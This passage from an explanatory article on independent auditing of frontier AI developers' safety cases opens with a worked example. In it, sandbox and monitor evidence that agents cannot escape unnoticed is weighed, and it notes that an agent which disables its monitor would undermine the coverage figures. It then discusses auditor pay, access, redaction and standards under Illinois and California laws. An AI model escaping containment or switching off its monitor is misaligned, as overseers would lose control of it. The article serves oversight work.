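| The sandbox blocks the known routes out | Attacks by a hired security team | Test |
| The monitor detects an agent that gets out | It flagged 490 of 500 staged escapes within the hour | Test |
| The monitor was running | Its log covers 49,900 of the 50,000 runs on the scheduler's list | Log |
| Staff respond to alerts in time | Times of alerts and shutdowns over six months | Log |
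| The staged escapes resemble real ones, and the monitor fails only at random | An analysis of possible routes and faults | Argument |

The monitor detected 98% of the staged escapes and covered 99.8% of runs. If both figures apply to real escapes, its chance of catching one is 0.98 × 0.998, or about 97.8%. About 2.2% of escapes would go unnoticed, so the evidence doesn't support a claim that "no agent" could escape unnoticed. It might support a claim that the monitor catches at least 95% of escapes.

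That calculation depends on the last row of the table. If an agent that escapes can also switch off the monitor, the 100 runs without coverage are not a random sample, and the 2.2% figure is meaningless. Those runs are the first place to look for escapes. The safety case could be wrong even if all the tests and logs are accurate, so the auditor has to challenge the argument as well as check the records.

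At AAL-2, auditors verify most or all aspects of a company's safety case, and at AAL-3 they directly verify every material aspect. Brundage and colleagues also want research towards a safety case for a whole organisation that would combine evidence about its models, hardware and governance.

A developer writing a safety case before a large training run has less evidence to use, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. The developer has to rely on results from earlier models, the strength of the containment and rules for when to stop the run. An auditor can later use logs from the run to check whether the developer followed those rules.

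### Who pays the auditor

Developers choose and pay their auditors under all the laws above. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both auditor bills, says she hears evaluators admit, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The bans on result-dependent fees in Illinois and California don't address this worry, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

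One response is to change who pays for audits. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pool money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at AAL-3 to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. At AAL-2 they would let the company pay, provided that the terms are disclosed, the auditor's dependence on any one client is limited, and people wait before moving between auditor and developer. AB 1405 has a narrower waiting period, which bars an auditor from assigning anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months.

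Another reply is to have evaluators compete. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September urging developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the developers' own safety staff and leave them full editorial control. An evaluator would then find it harder to overlook a problem that a rival might publish. The people proposing these reforms have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which assess AI systems or sell related services.

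### What auditors may see and publish

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, because a published weakness can help attackers and stolen model files would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. Other industries protect confidential information with isolated rooms, monitored computers and teams that take no part in competitive decisions. When auditors test models, software can protect both the developer and the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, PySyft, on protected graphics processors, but so far only with small models that were not in production.

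These arrangements protect the evidence during the audit but don't determine what the public learns afterwards. The Financial Express columnist distinguishes between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment, and suggests that an independent security expert decide what to withhold. The published report would still give the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. Illinois requires reasons for redactions but lets the developer decide what to redact. Brundage and colleagues would at least send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

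Under one proposal, auditors would draw adverse inferences when a company withholds evidence without good reason, as financial auditors may. For example, if an auditor asked for a monitor's log and the company provided only a summary without good reason, the auditor would state that the company had not shown that the monitor ran.

### Auditing against missing standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its witness said the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them would produce audits of uneven quality and cause distrust. The final law only partly addresses this by requiring auditors to file a written procedure that refers to applicable standards, such as those of ISO and NIST. No standard yet specifies how much evidence is needed to show that a frontier developer's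 safeguards worked, though the working groups under SB 813 may help write one. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to set standards for auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

The problem is more awkward in Illinois, where auditors measure a developer largely against its own framework and breaking the framework carries a penalty. A careful company that promises to review every alert within 30 minutes can therefore be fined for missing one, while a company that promises to "respond appropriately" has little risk of a fine. Such a vague promise would not meet the ISAE 3000 requirement for suitable criteria. The Act somewhat limits the incentive to be vague, because frameworks must cover ten subjects and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can compare companies' promises,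 but the Act sets no minimum level of precision for them.

Legal duties may also change how companies treat an audit. Bauer-Kahan fears that developers will test their models for show and thinks strong requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right about different kinds of evidence, because a law can more easily make a developer keep a monitor's log for a year and hand it over than make staff tell an auditor which alerts they have learned to ignore.
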